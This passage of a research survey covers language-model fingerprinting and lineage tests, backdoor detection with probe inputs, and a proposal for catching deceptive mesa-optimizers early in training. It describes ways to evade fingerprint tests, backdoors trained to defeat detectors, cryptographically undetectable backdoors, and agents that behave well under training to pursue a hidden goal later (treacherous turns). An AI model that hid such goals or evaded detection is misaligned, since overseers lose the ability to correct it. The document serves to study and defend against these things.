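| LLMmap | Signatures from eight questions | Text | 0.632 | 25.3% |

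LLM DNA has a higher AUC than SetPrint but finds fewer related models at the strict cut-off. Small differences between rows mean little, because Han and colleagues got 32.0% instead of 36.6% when they ran ZeroPrint themselves.

Access to the weights helps much more than any refinement of the questions. According to Shao and colleagues, methods that compare weights directly are nearly perfect on LeaFBench. Tong and colleagues reported almost perfect results on the same benchmark for SeedPrints, which requires feeding random vectors to the suspect model and reading its logits or final hidden vector.

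White-box access does not guarantee a low error rate, though. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) found that REEF often flags independent models. In a comparison in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), REEF gave four models derived from Mistral-7B scores of 0.85 to 0.89, and gave the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B 0.83. With REEF's usual cut-off of 0.8, Yi would count as a copy of Mistral.

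### How SetPrint uses misspellings

SetPrint compares two models without requiring the investigator to train a classifier. It takes the first 20 words of each of four programming questions and makes four misspelled versions of each. The investigator sends the originals and the misspelled versions to both models ten times each, for a total of 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 responses per model. A separate program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each misspelled version, SetPrint calculates a response change by subtracting the average list for the original question from the average list for the misspelled version, then scaling the result to length 1.

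Let r(i) be the source's response change for misspelling i and t(i) the suspect's. With r̄ and t̄ as the averages over all 16 misspellings, the score is

τ = (1/16) Σ (r(i) − r̄) · (t(i) − t̄).

The score is high if the same misspellings move both models' answers in the same unusual directions. Subtracting the averages removes the general effect of misspellings on a model. SetPrint's inputs remain readable, so its results do not show that the same subtraction would work on random tokens.

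Han and colleagues checked where the signal comes from by shuffling the suspect's 16 changes. Shuffling all of them reduced the AUC from 0.776 to 0.494, no better than guessing. Shuffling only among misspellings of the same question reduced it to 0.746. So most of the signal comes from how a model reacts to errors in a particular question, and the exact errors matter less.

ZeroPrint replaces words in a question with similar ones and estimates how strongly the answer responds. Shao and colleagues support this method with a theorem about a single node that computes f(Wx + K). Under some approximations, the rate at which the node's output changes with x carries at least four times as much statistical information about the weight W as the output does. But the theorem treats x as a random number that the observer doesn't see, whereas an investigator chooses the inputs. The benchmark results are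 therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Stemma and inherited mistakes

Fine-tuning can change a model's wording without changing its opinions about the answer. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions. A model's choices divide the questions into decision regions, one for each option, and a derived model should inherit much of that division. The investigator needs the source's logits but only text from the suspect. The method has four steps:

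1. Give the source 3,000 questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test, with the four options of each question in four different orders.
2. Keep the questions on which the source picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders, while an unrelated model picks that option in fewer than half.
3. Rank these questions by how strongly the source prefers its wrong option and how rarely the unrelated model picks it, then keep the top 40.
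4. Give the 40 questions to the suspect in all four orders and calculate the share of its 160 answers that match the source's choice.

Wrong answers are more useful because capable models tend to agree on the right ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen2.5-7B as the source. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version matched the source's answer 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Guessing among four options would also give about 10 matches.

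The evaluation of Stemma used 56 public models in seven groups, each descended from a different pretrained model. Fourteen served as sources, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. With randomly chosen questions, it found only 14.3%.

None of four competing black-box methods found more than 19.4% of related pairs, but the comparison partly reflects formatting. The pretrained sources received plain text, while most suspects received the same questions in a chat format. When every model received plain text, Model Provenance Testing, which compares the next token after 5,000 prompts, found 81.6% of related pairs. Stemma found 89.8%, although Model Provenance Testing had the higher AUC (0.988 against 0.965). Stemma's large lead in the main test therefore comes mostly from tolerating different formats,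 which is still useful to an investigator who cannot control how a service formats its prompts.

The 1% false positive rate is also based on at most six false matches among 672 unrelated pairs, and the same pairs were used to set the cut-off. In 96 of these pairs, the two models come from different Qwen groups and so may share much of their training data. If all six false matches were among those 96, their false positive rate would be about 6%.

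Two separately trained models could pick the same wrong option because the same misleading text appeared in both training sets, so shared mistakes don't prove shared weights. Testing this possibility requires models that share training data but no weights.

### When shared data looks like shared ancestry

Wu and colleagues provide such a test in TokenPrint, which gives two models factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" and compares the 20 next tokens that each model scores highest in a layer near the output. If the two lists contain 27 different tokens in total and share 13 of them, for example, the overlap is 13/27, or 0.48.

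The table gives the average overlap for each kind of relationship, before and after a correction for shared vocabulary.

| Relationship | Pairs | Raw overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Different sizes within one model group | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Older and newer models from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
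| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

In the raw figures, separately trained models resemble each other more than fine-tuned models resemble their own bases. A similarity cut-off low enough to match a typical fine-tuned model in this experiment to its base would also match models that share no weights.

Some of the raw overlap may arise because two models with the same tokenizer often list the same common tokens, whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues estimated this baseline by comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a *different* prompt, then subtracted it. The correction removes 0.13 from the identical-data pairs and 0.06 from the fine-tuned pairs. The identical-data pairs still overlap more, but the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, which is too small to distinguish the two relationships with three pairs of each kind.

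The problem is less severe for lightly modified models. The three fine-tuned models in the table had extensive further training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions stayed much closer to their bases, at 0.81 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B. The highest raw score for two separate models trained on identical data was 0.51. TokenPrint can therefore distinguish a lightly modified copy from a separate model trained on the same data, but a heavily modified copy can score lower than the separate model.

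The pairs trained on identical data were Pythia models of different sizes, so their similarity might have come from a shared design or developer. Wu and colleagues tested this with other models trained on the Pile, the same public text collection, this time using the models' final outputs. The corrected overlap was 0.43 among the Pythia models. It was also 0.43 between Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, which came from a separate project, and between Pythia and RWKV models, which are not transformers. For Cerebras-GPT, which came from another company and used another tokenizer, it was 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15. The order of the training data made almost no difference. The raw overlap was 0.463 for models trained in the same order and 0.462 for models trained in different orders.

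Shared factual knowledge does not fully explain the effect either. Two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

Suzuki and colleagues could use ordinary text to tell apart models trained on the same data, even when only their initialization differed. A lineage test could therefore, in principle, distinguish a copy of a model from a separate model trained on the same data. To show that a test does this, its developers would have to include same-data models among the unrelated pairs and report the false positive rate for those pairs separately.

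### What modifications do to the signal

Most fine-tuning leaves a model recognisable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models derived from five bases. Their method, LLMPrint, uses a prompt that asks for a random word, followed by a string of tokens. A computer search finds a string that makes the source model slightly prefer one of two particular words. The investigator repeats this for 300 pairs of words and counts how many of the source model's preferences the suspect model shares.

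With text-only access, LLMPrint identified 87–96% of the fine-tuned models, depending on the base, and 81–98% of the quantized ones. Its false positive rate was at most 1.5%. The models it missed had often lost much of their general ability. Those derived from Mistral, for instance, scored about 20% lower on standard tests. However, every unrelated model tested descended from one of the other four bases, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of shared data.

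When Zhang and colleagues compared LLMPrint with Stemma, LLMPrint detected only 7.1% of related pairs. They used 100 word pairs and a shorter search because they estimated that the full version would take more than 240 days on one graphics processor. The low detection rate may be due to the reduced search, the different formats or the choice of models, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original figures.

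Mild quantization has a small effect. In TokenPrint, an 8-bit version of a model had an overlap of 0.92 with the original. Two 4-bit versions scored 0.85 and 0.82, and the second is barely above 0.81, the highest score between two different models in the collection.

The Stemma results include merged models but do not give a separate detection rate for them, so it is harder to judge how well text-based signatures work on merged models. Wang and colleagues tested merged models with GhostSpec, a method that compares the singular values of models' weights. These values measure how strongly a table of weights stretches inputs along its main directions. Fine-tuning mostly changes the small singular values and leaves the large ones in place. A merged descendant of Llama 2 scored 0.976, as high as copies that behaved exactly like the original, while two unrelated models scored 0 and 0.50. Since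 a merged model inherits weights from several sources, a match with one of them does not rule out the others.

GhostSpec also recognised Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, with a score of 0.95. Comparing the weights directly gave only 0.51, because long further training had changed them considerably.

A distilled student often starts from an existing base model, so it inherits weights from that base but not from its teacher. Wu and colleagues used TokenPrint to look for the bases of five DeepSeek-R1 students among 33 candidates. The true base was the closest match for one student and the second closest for the other four. In most of those four cases, the closest match was a sibling of the base or a newer model from the same developer. TokenPrint is therefore better at identifying the base's model family than the exact base.

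Changing the system prompt can defeat tests that depend on wording. Zhang and colleagues ran seven instruction-tuned models under 11 alternative settings, including role-play instructions, step-by-step reasoning, added documents and different temperatures. Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, and no other method found more than 22.6%. Stemma's rate is higher here than in its main test because this experiment left out fine-tuned, merged and quantized descendants, which are harder to recognise.

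### Owners who try to hide a model's origin

Tests that still recognise a model after ordinary modification can fail when someone deliberately disguises it. Hu and colleagues found that a model's owner could evade LLMPrint completely if they knew the exact secret prompts. When the owner knew only the general method, the test still recognised nearly all the models. It is therefore important to keep the test inputs secret.

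Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against deliberate evasion. They acknowledge that its public question set is a weakness, and suggest using private questions or a mixture of sources.

Shao and colleagues report that ZeroPrint's similarity scores for a model and its own disguised version stayed between 0.87 and 0.91 when an owner interfered with the questions or the answers. Without scores for unrelated models under the same interference, we cannot tell how many disguised models the test would catch.

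A model's weights can also change considerably without changing its behaviour. On two copies of Llama 2 altered in this way, the score from comparing weights directly fell to 0.60 and 0.39, while GhostSpec still scored 0.976 because it uses quantities that the alterations don't change.

SELF points out that if a test depends on chosen inputs, an accuser could also cheat by searching for inputs that make an unrelated model look like their own, then claiming ownership of it. Tests that examine only the weights avoid this risk, and having an independent examiner choose the inputs would too.

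### Separating shared weights, data and teachers

Two models can match because they share weights, training data or a teacher. The most direct way to identify shared weights is to inspect them, which requires white-box access. Models trained separately from different initializations should have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text, so a test like GhostSpec should classify them as unrelated. But the unrelated models in the published GhostSpec comparison came from different developers, and no pair was known to share training data.

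An investigator who has only text from the models needs reference models that share the source's training data but not its weights. If a suspect resembles the source no more than those models do, shared data is enough to explain the resemblance. Pythia and the other models trained on the Pile make this comparison possible, but most commercial developers do not publish their training data. Where the candidate data is public, the investigator can also check the suspect's text against it, using a classifier like the one in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. A match would be evidence of shared data but would not rule out shared weights, because a copied model also carries traces of its source's data.

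An investigator can test for a shared teacher by comparing the student with the model it started from. Wu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher of the DeepSeek-R1 students. The Llama-based student gave the same top answer as DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for its base, Llama-3.1-8B. This ten-point gain suggests that the teacher, and not only the inherited weights, influenced the student's answers.

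The level of agreement alone would have been misleading, because Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the students, agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts, more than any student did. Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to similar data among a cluster of models from Chinese laboratories, and the students did not stand out from that cluster.

Students that share a teacher but start from unrelated base models provide another control, because they share neither weights nor a pretraining source. The Llama-based student's closest match among the Qwen-based students had a raw overlap of 0.24, barely above the 0.22 average for models with no documented relationship. At least on short factual prompts, sharing a teacher increased overlap much less than sharing pretraining data.

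## Can probe inputs expose a hidden behaviour without its trigger?

Probe inputs can expose a hidden behaviour in small image classifiers, usually after researchers have optimized the inputs on many networks, some with a hidden behaviour and some without. Experiments with plain noise have given conflicting results. For large language models, the most successful methods search for the trigger or examine the model's internals. A theorem shows that queries alone can't reveal some backdoors.

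Backdoors offer the best-controlled test of whether responses to unfamiliar inputs reveal a learned rule. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which networks contain the extra rule, and they can train clean networks of the same design for comparison. They can also start every network from different random weights, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising an initialization. The test is hard because a backdoored, or Trojaned, network behaves normally until the trigger appears. In a standard example, a classifier reads road signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign.

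### The pull of the target class

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, tested whether noise alone can reveal a backdoor. To create the backdoor, they added a small patch of pixels to some training images and relabelled them as a chosen target class. They then tested the trained networks on images with increasing amounts of noise. The noise had little effect on a clean network's predictions, but it shifted a backdoored network's predictions towards the target class, often with high confidence.

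They summarized this with a titration score, named after the chemist's practice of adding a solution gradually until a reaction occurs. For noise with standard deviation σ and a confidence threshold γ, the score is

T(σ, γ) = (noisy pictures whose most likely class has a probability above γ) / (all noisy pictures).

If a network assigns more than 95% probability to some class for 180 of 200 noisy pictures, its score at γ = 0.95 is 0.9. As σ increased, the score rose quickly for backdoored networks and slowly for clean ones. The score counts confident answers for any class, so an investigator has to check separately which class receives them. The test needs only black-box access that includes probabilities. It doesn't require real pictures, because purely random pixels gave nearly the same curves.

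The table shows scores for pure noise with γ = 0.95. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and pictures | σ | One clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
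| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

The gaps are wide, but Erichson and colleagues chose each noise level because the clean and backdoored curves differed greatly there. They also had only one clean network per row, and a test that wrongly flagged 45% of clean networks would still correctly clear all five about 5% of the time. A high score also doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor, since a clean ResNet early in its training became more confident as the noise grew.

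The pull differs from the drift towards the best constant guess that Kang and colleagues described. If an attacker relabels 5% of the pictures in a balanced ten-class dataset as the target class, drawing them evenly from all classes, the target's share of the labels rises from 10% to 14.5%. The best constant guess therefore gives the target a probability of 14.5%, far below 95%.

Weak noise can't explain the pull either. If g(i) is the rate at which a class's logit changes with pixel i, and η(i) is random noise with an average of zero, the average change in the logit is about

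σ Σ g(i) E[η(i)] = 0.

The pull must therefore come from the network's nonlinear response to strong noise. Suppose a node computes max(0, u − 3), where u measures how closely the input resembles the trigger, and its output raises only the target's logit. Weak noise that moves u to 2 or −2 leaves the output at 0. If stronger noise moves u to 4 or −4 with equal probability, the node outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the target's logit rises on average.

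### Why other noise experiments disagree

Two other papers got much weaker results from plain noise. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier on networks' logits for up to ten images of random pixels. It detected backdoors in digit classifiers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94, but for photographs and road signs the AUC was only 0.50 to 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) found that strong input noise pushed networks towards predicting one class, but in backdoored networks that class was not reliably the backdoor's target.

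Differences in noise strength may explain the disagreement. Kolouri and colleagues drew pixel values from the normal range of 0 to 255, and Ren and colleagues clipped their noisy pictures back to that range. Erichson and colleagues used a formula with no such limit. Their noise had a standard deviation of up to 100, while the trigger pixels they added had intensities of only 0.5 to 2. If this is the reason, the method depends on inputs far more extreme than any picture, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files would block it.

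Kolouri and colleagues also used triggers that worked only on pictures from one class, while Erichson and colleagues used triggers that worked on any picture, which may make it easier for noise to set them off.

Ren and colleagues got a much clearer signal by adding the noise inside the network. Their method, APEX, adds random numbers to the output of every activation layer and records the predicted class over many runs, typically 1,000. They prove that for a ReLU network with enough noise, the input stops mattering. The logit of class k can be written as

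s(k) = σ a(k) + e(k),

where a(k) depends only on the weights and the random numbers, and e(k) also depends on the input but never exceeds some bound C in size. If the largest a(k) leads the next by δ, every input gets the same prediction once σ is above 2C/δ. With C = 5 and δ = 0.5, that happens above σ = 20. The predictions that remain vary with the random numbers, and their distribution is a property of the network.

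Clean networks spread these predictions over many classes, while backdoored ones assigned the vast majority to the target class. The pattern held for five ways of planting a backdoor and three combinations of network and dataset. It was weaker in shallow networks and in a vision transformer, whose predictions first concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again as the noise grew. Ren and colleagues compared average spreads and gave no false positive rate. The method also needs white-box access.

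### Training the probes along with the detector

Kolouri and colleagues got far better results from the same number of images by optimizing the pixels. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Train many clean and backdoored networks and label each one.
2. Start with a few probe images and send them to every network.
3. Join each network's logits into one list, and have a meta-classifier predict from it whether the network has a backdoor.
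4. Adjust both the meta-classifier and the pixels of the probe images to reduce its errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then test the result on new networks with triggers that the training networks did not have.

If f(n) is the n-th network, z(1) to z(M) are the probe images, h is the meta-classifier and c(n) is the correct label, the loop looks for the z and h that minimize

Σ L( h( f(n)(z(1)), …, f(n)(z(M)) ), c(n) ),

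plus a penalty that keeps the images smooth. Calculating how to change the pixels requires the weights of the training networks, which the researchers have. Testing a suspect network requires only its logits for the finished images.

The table compares ten random images with ten optimized ones. Each row draws on 1,000 to 2,000 networks, half of them backdoored.

| Pictures and network | AUC, random images | AUC, optimized images |
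|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, VGG-like | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-like | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Road signs, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Road signs, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, ResNet-like | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each optimized image comes to contain many possible triggers, so a network with a real trigger is likely to react to something in it. If so, an image can expose the behaviour without containing the exact trigger, but it must contain something similar. Consistent with this, the AUC for road signs dropped to 0.80–0.83 when the triggers in the test networks were larger or smaller than those in the training networks.

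Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used a similar loop but prepared it for a wider range of attacks. They trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks for each task as stand-ins for the networks they wanted to judge. Because an investigator doesn't know what the attacker did, they gave each backdoored stand-in a random trigger. An input x becomes

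x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) t + αx),

where t is the trigger pattern, m is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. If m covers a small square and α is 0, the trigger is a solid patch. If m covers the whole picture and α is 0.9, it is a faint overlay.

The ten probe inputs started as random noise, and training tuned them together with the meta-classifier. On digits, photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews, the AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, with an average above 0.97. Preparing the digit detector took about 14 hours, but checking a network then took only a few milliseconds. The stand-ins didn't have to be good at the task. Those for CIFAR-10 classified only 39% of pictures correctly, compared with 61% for the networks under test.

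Xu and colleagues also tested the detector on kinds of backdoor and network that it had not met in training:

| New feature of the suspect networks | AUC |
|---|---|
| Larger triggers, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.89–1.00 |
| A trigger that moves every class to the next one | 0.99–1.00 |
| An attacker who retrains a finished network using generated data | 0.99–1.00 |
| A backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the network | 0.93–0.99 |
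| A network design missing from the training set | 0.81–0.90 |

Label skew might explain some of such a detector's success, but it can't explain all of it. Planting a backdoor can change the mix of labels, and a detector could respond to the resulting skew in a model's default output instead of to the hidden rule. In the stand-ins with the most poisoned data, the added examples amounted to half of the original dataset, which for ten balanced classes raises the target's share of the labels from 10% to 40%. But a trigger that moves every class to the next leaves the shares equal, and the detector found nearly all of those backdoors.

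The detector depended on examples of backdoors. When Xu and colleagues trained it only on clean networks and had it flag anything unusual, its AUC ranged from nearly 1.00 on some tasks to 0.5 or less on others.

An attacker who knows both the probes and the meta-classifier can defeat either method by training the backdoored network to produce outputs that the detector classifies as clean. To counter this, Xu and colleagues gave the meta-classifier new random weights for each check and tuned new probes to fit it. Against attackers who knew the procedure but not the random weights, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

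### Detection in large language models

Success on small classifiers has not carried over to large language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and ran competitive tests of detection methods. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The report describes language models as an unsolved challenge, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

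Part of the difficulty is that optimizing a probe requires changing it in tiny steps, which is possible with pixels but not with words. For the film reviews, Xu and colleagues instead fed tuned numbers into the network in place of word embeddings, which can't be done with text-only access. Later trained detectors for language models use other signals. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that looks for attention heads that focus heavily on trigger words, and another that uses logits.

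According to Reese and colleagues, the most successful approach in the programme was trigger inversion, which works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. Results vary widely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites one method that detected 36 of 41 language models with planted behaviours and flagged no clean ones. In an earlier competition, search methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models, about the same as randomly sampled sentences.

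Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model, without running the suspect model, and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token. These raw scores are of little use alone, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore looks for tokens whose scores are unusual compared with several clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this score low, the method found none of their triggers, although the backdoors worked as well as before.

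Another option is to watch for the trigger while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that activation-based detectors recognised inputs containing a simple trigger with AUCs above 0.94. On a trigger that depended on context, two standard detectors performed close to chance, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. This kind of monitoring only classifies individual inputs, so it can't show that a model has no hidden behaviour before anyone has used the trigger.

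### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

An investigator who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can sometimes learn what the fine-tuning was about from text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and compared their activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

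δ(j) = average of [ h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j) ],

where h(j) is the list of activations at position j. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves the change that fine-tuning made everywhere.

They interpret this difference in two ways. One method finds the tokens it most resembles. The other adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. For a model that had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning, the first method found tokens including "cat" and "kitty", and the second changed a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about coffee for cat lovers.

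The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of which had learned false facts or bad advice. Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to another language model, GPT-5, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five questions to each pair of models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

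These traces are much weaker in more realistic models. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data reduced them sharply, even when it made up one-eleventh of the mix. With equal parts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. The web text made one of the three models tested noticeably worse at learning the false facts, but affected the other two much less. Broad training to make a model a good chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the strong traces come from overfitting to examples that all share one subject.

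The experiment also differs from a backdoor test in two ways. GPT-5 knew that someone had fine-tuned the model and only had to work out the purpose, so the 91% doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms on harmless models. And the models mostly showed their new behaviour without a secret trigger. A backdoor that rarely activates might leave a much smaller average difference on ordinary text.

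### Backdoors that no query can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce.

Suppose a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a component that checks whether the least significant digits of an application form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier reverses its decision. The company can then sell small adjustments that turn a refusal into an approval. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

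In formal terms, let h be the original classifier and h̃ the altered one. For every efficient algorithm that can query both,

P( the algorithm finds an x with h̃(x) ≠ h(x) )

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the length k of the key grows. Noise inputs do no better. If one string in 2^128 is a valid signature, a trillion random probes per second for a billion years would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

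This result covers only black-box access. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a second construction that hides a backdoor even from an investigator who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which training adjusts only the output layer and the hidden layer keeps its random weights. The attacker uses honest data and the honest training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a hidden behaviour can come entirely from a network's initialization. Goldwasser and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that the client supply the random numbers. Khilar cites later theorems that extend this kind of result to larger networks.

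*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who only poison training data can't achieve the same secrecy. To install a trigger rule this way, the training procedure must learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, both attacker and defender could learn a trigger defined by one secret position, but both stayed at chance on a cryptographically hard trigger.

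Kaneko's argument is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples of inputs that do and don't set it off. It doesn't guarantee that an investigator can get such examples or tell that a model has a backdoor.

### Planted rules and rules that arise by themselves

A strategy that a network develops during ordinary training could be easier to find than a planted one, because nobody has hidden it behind a secret key or tested it against detectors. The features that trigger it are often common. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass. A few pictures of cows on a beach would expose this strategy. HANS used readable sentences to expose shortcuts in language models in the same way.

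Other differences make planted rules easier to detect. Attackers usually train a backdoor until it works nearly every time, and it typically sends many different inputs to one class. The noise methods test for this bias toward one class, but a network that counts parentheses instead of checking their nesting has no such target class. Researchers also have clean networks to compare with those containing planted rules, whereas a natural shortcut may be present in every network they train. For example, all 100 copies of BERT failed on passive sentences.

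The trained detectors also need many labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. Researchers can make thousands of backdoored networks, but they can't generate examples of a strategy they don't know how to produce, such as deception that emerges during training. A detector trained on backdoors might still respond to such strategies, but the high AUCs for planted triggers don't measure how often it would.

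Natural shortcuts also make the false positive rate harder to interpret. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers. If a detector flags a supposedly clean network because of one, a benchmark that counts only planted backdoors will record a false positive, even though the detector has found a real weakness.

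## Could such a signature catch a dangerous strategy early in training?

A signature might catch a dangerous strategy early in training, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this. A 2023 proposal explains how it could work, and later experiments support some of its premises. Two essential premises remain untested. The first is that a dangerous strategy leaves a recognisable pattern in responses to unfamiliar inputs. The second is that developers could learn this pattern from a small model and find it in a larger one. Deception, the proposal's main target, might also develop too late for an early check.

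### The proposal and its premises

A researcher writing as JDP made the proposal in a section of janus's post *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct* (2023). It rests on five premises:

1. Training runs on the same data can settle into different basins.
2. Most barriers between runs disappear once researchers correct for node order, but some of the rest separate networks with different generalization strategies.
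3. A run settles into its basin early.
4. Networks with different strategies respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.
5. As models grow, they develop fewer and fewer fundamentally new strategies.

If all this is true, developers could train models too small to be dangerous and record how those with a bad strategy respond to unfamiliar inputs. They could then look for the same pattern early in a large model's training and, if they found it, restart the run with a new seed.

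JDP argues that a network's answer to a strange input reflects how the network works, even if it looks like noise, because the network computes it with the same weights it uses for familiar inputs. Training pushes networks to agree wherever the data determines the answer, so differences between them are more likely to appear on unfamiliar inputs. On this view, each response helps a little to distinguish the network from others that fit the data equally well.

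However, that information could reflect the initialization, the order of the data or the network's default output rather than the strategy. janus considered the matches between OpenAI's models encouraging for JDP's plan, but those matches concern lineage, whereas the plan needs a signature that stays the same when the initialization changes. Every restart begins from new random weights, and a small model can't have the same initialization as a large one. One commenter on the post similarly noted that janus's fingerprint may depend on meaningless differences between initializations and that JDP's test would have to be much less sensitive to them.

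### Mesa-optimizers and deception

The strategies that JDP wants to catch belong to deceptive mesa-optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and its objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, if every door in an agent's training mazes is red, the agent may learn to look for red things instead of doors. A maze with blue doors would reveal the difference.

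Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it computes its outputs, so no set of responses can establish that it is one. Responses could still show that a network is pursuing the wrong goal. Detecting a wrong goal matters more for safety because, as commenters on janus's post pointed out, a mesa-optimizer with the right goal may be harmless or even desirable.

Deceptive alignment is when a mesa-optimizer pursues the training objective only because this helps it achieve a different objective later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that makes five attempts at navigating a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. Training can change the agent after each of the first two attempts, but not later. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training will replace its objective, and it will reach B only once. If it goes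 to A on the first two attempts, it can reach B on the remaining three.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behaviour. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, have some model of the objective that training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

JDP cites a toy program as evidence that such behaviour is possible. *Trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* (MadHatter, 2022) describes an agent on a grid that was rewarded for moving up while staying close to a diagonal line. Training covered only heights up to 5, and from height 6 the agent was free of human control. A simple agent that looked one step ahead kept to the diagonal after training. A second agent could plan 12 steps ahead and had built-in knowledge of when humans could control it and how training would change it. It followed the diagonal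 until it was free, then left the line.

MadHatter later found a bug that made this outcome more likely. After fixing it, MadHatter ran the second agent with 20 seeds. Two runs were deceptive, though less so than the original. Seven were openly misaligned or failed to climb very high, six were mostly aligned, and five were almost fully aligned. The result shows that the seed can determine whether an agent turns deceptive, but only for an agent that was given the necessary knowledge in advance.

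A treacherous turn is the moment when a system that has behaved well while weak starts to pursue its own aims. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduced a highly simplified version in an existing grid world. In a more general setting, ordinary training did not produce the behaviour, although the researchers could train agents to show it.

### Checking a model before it can hide

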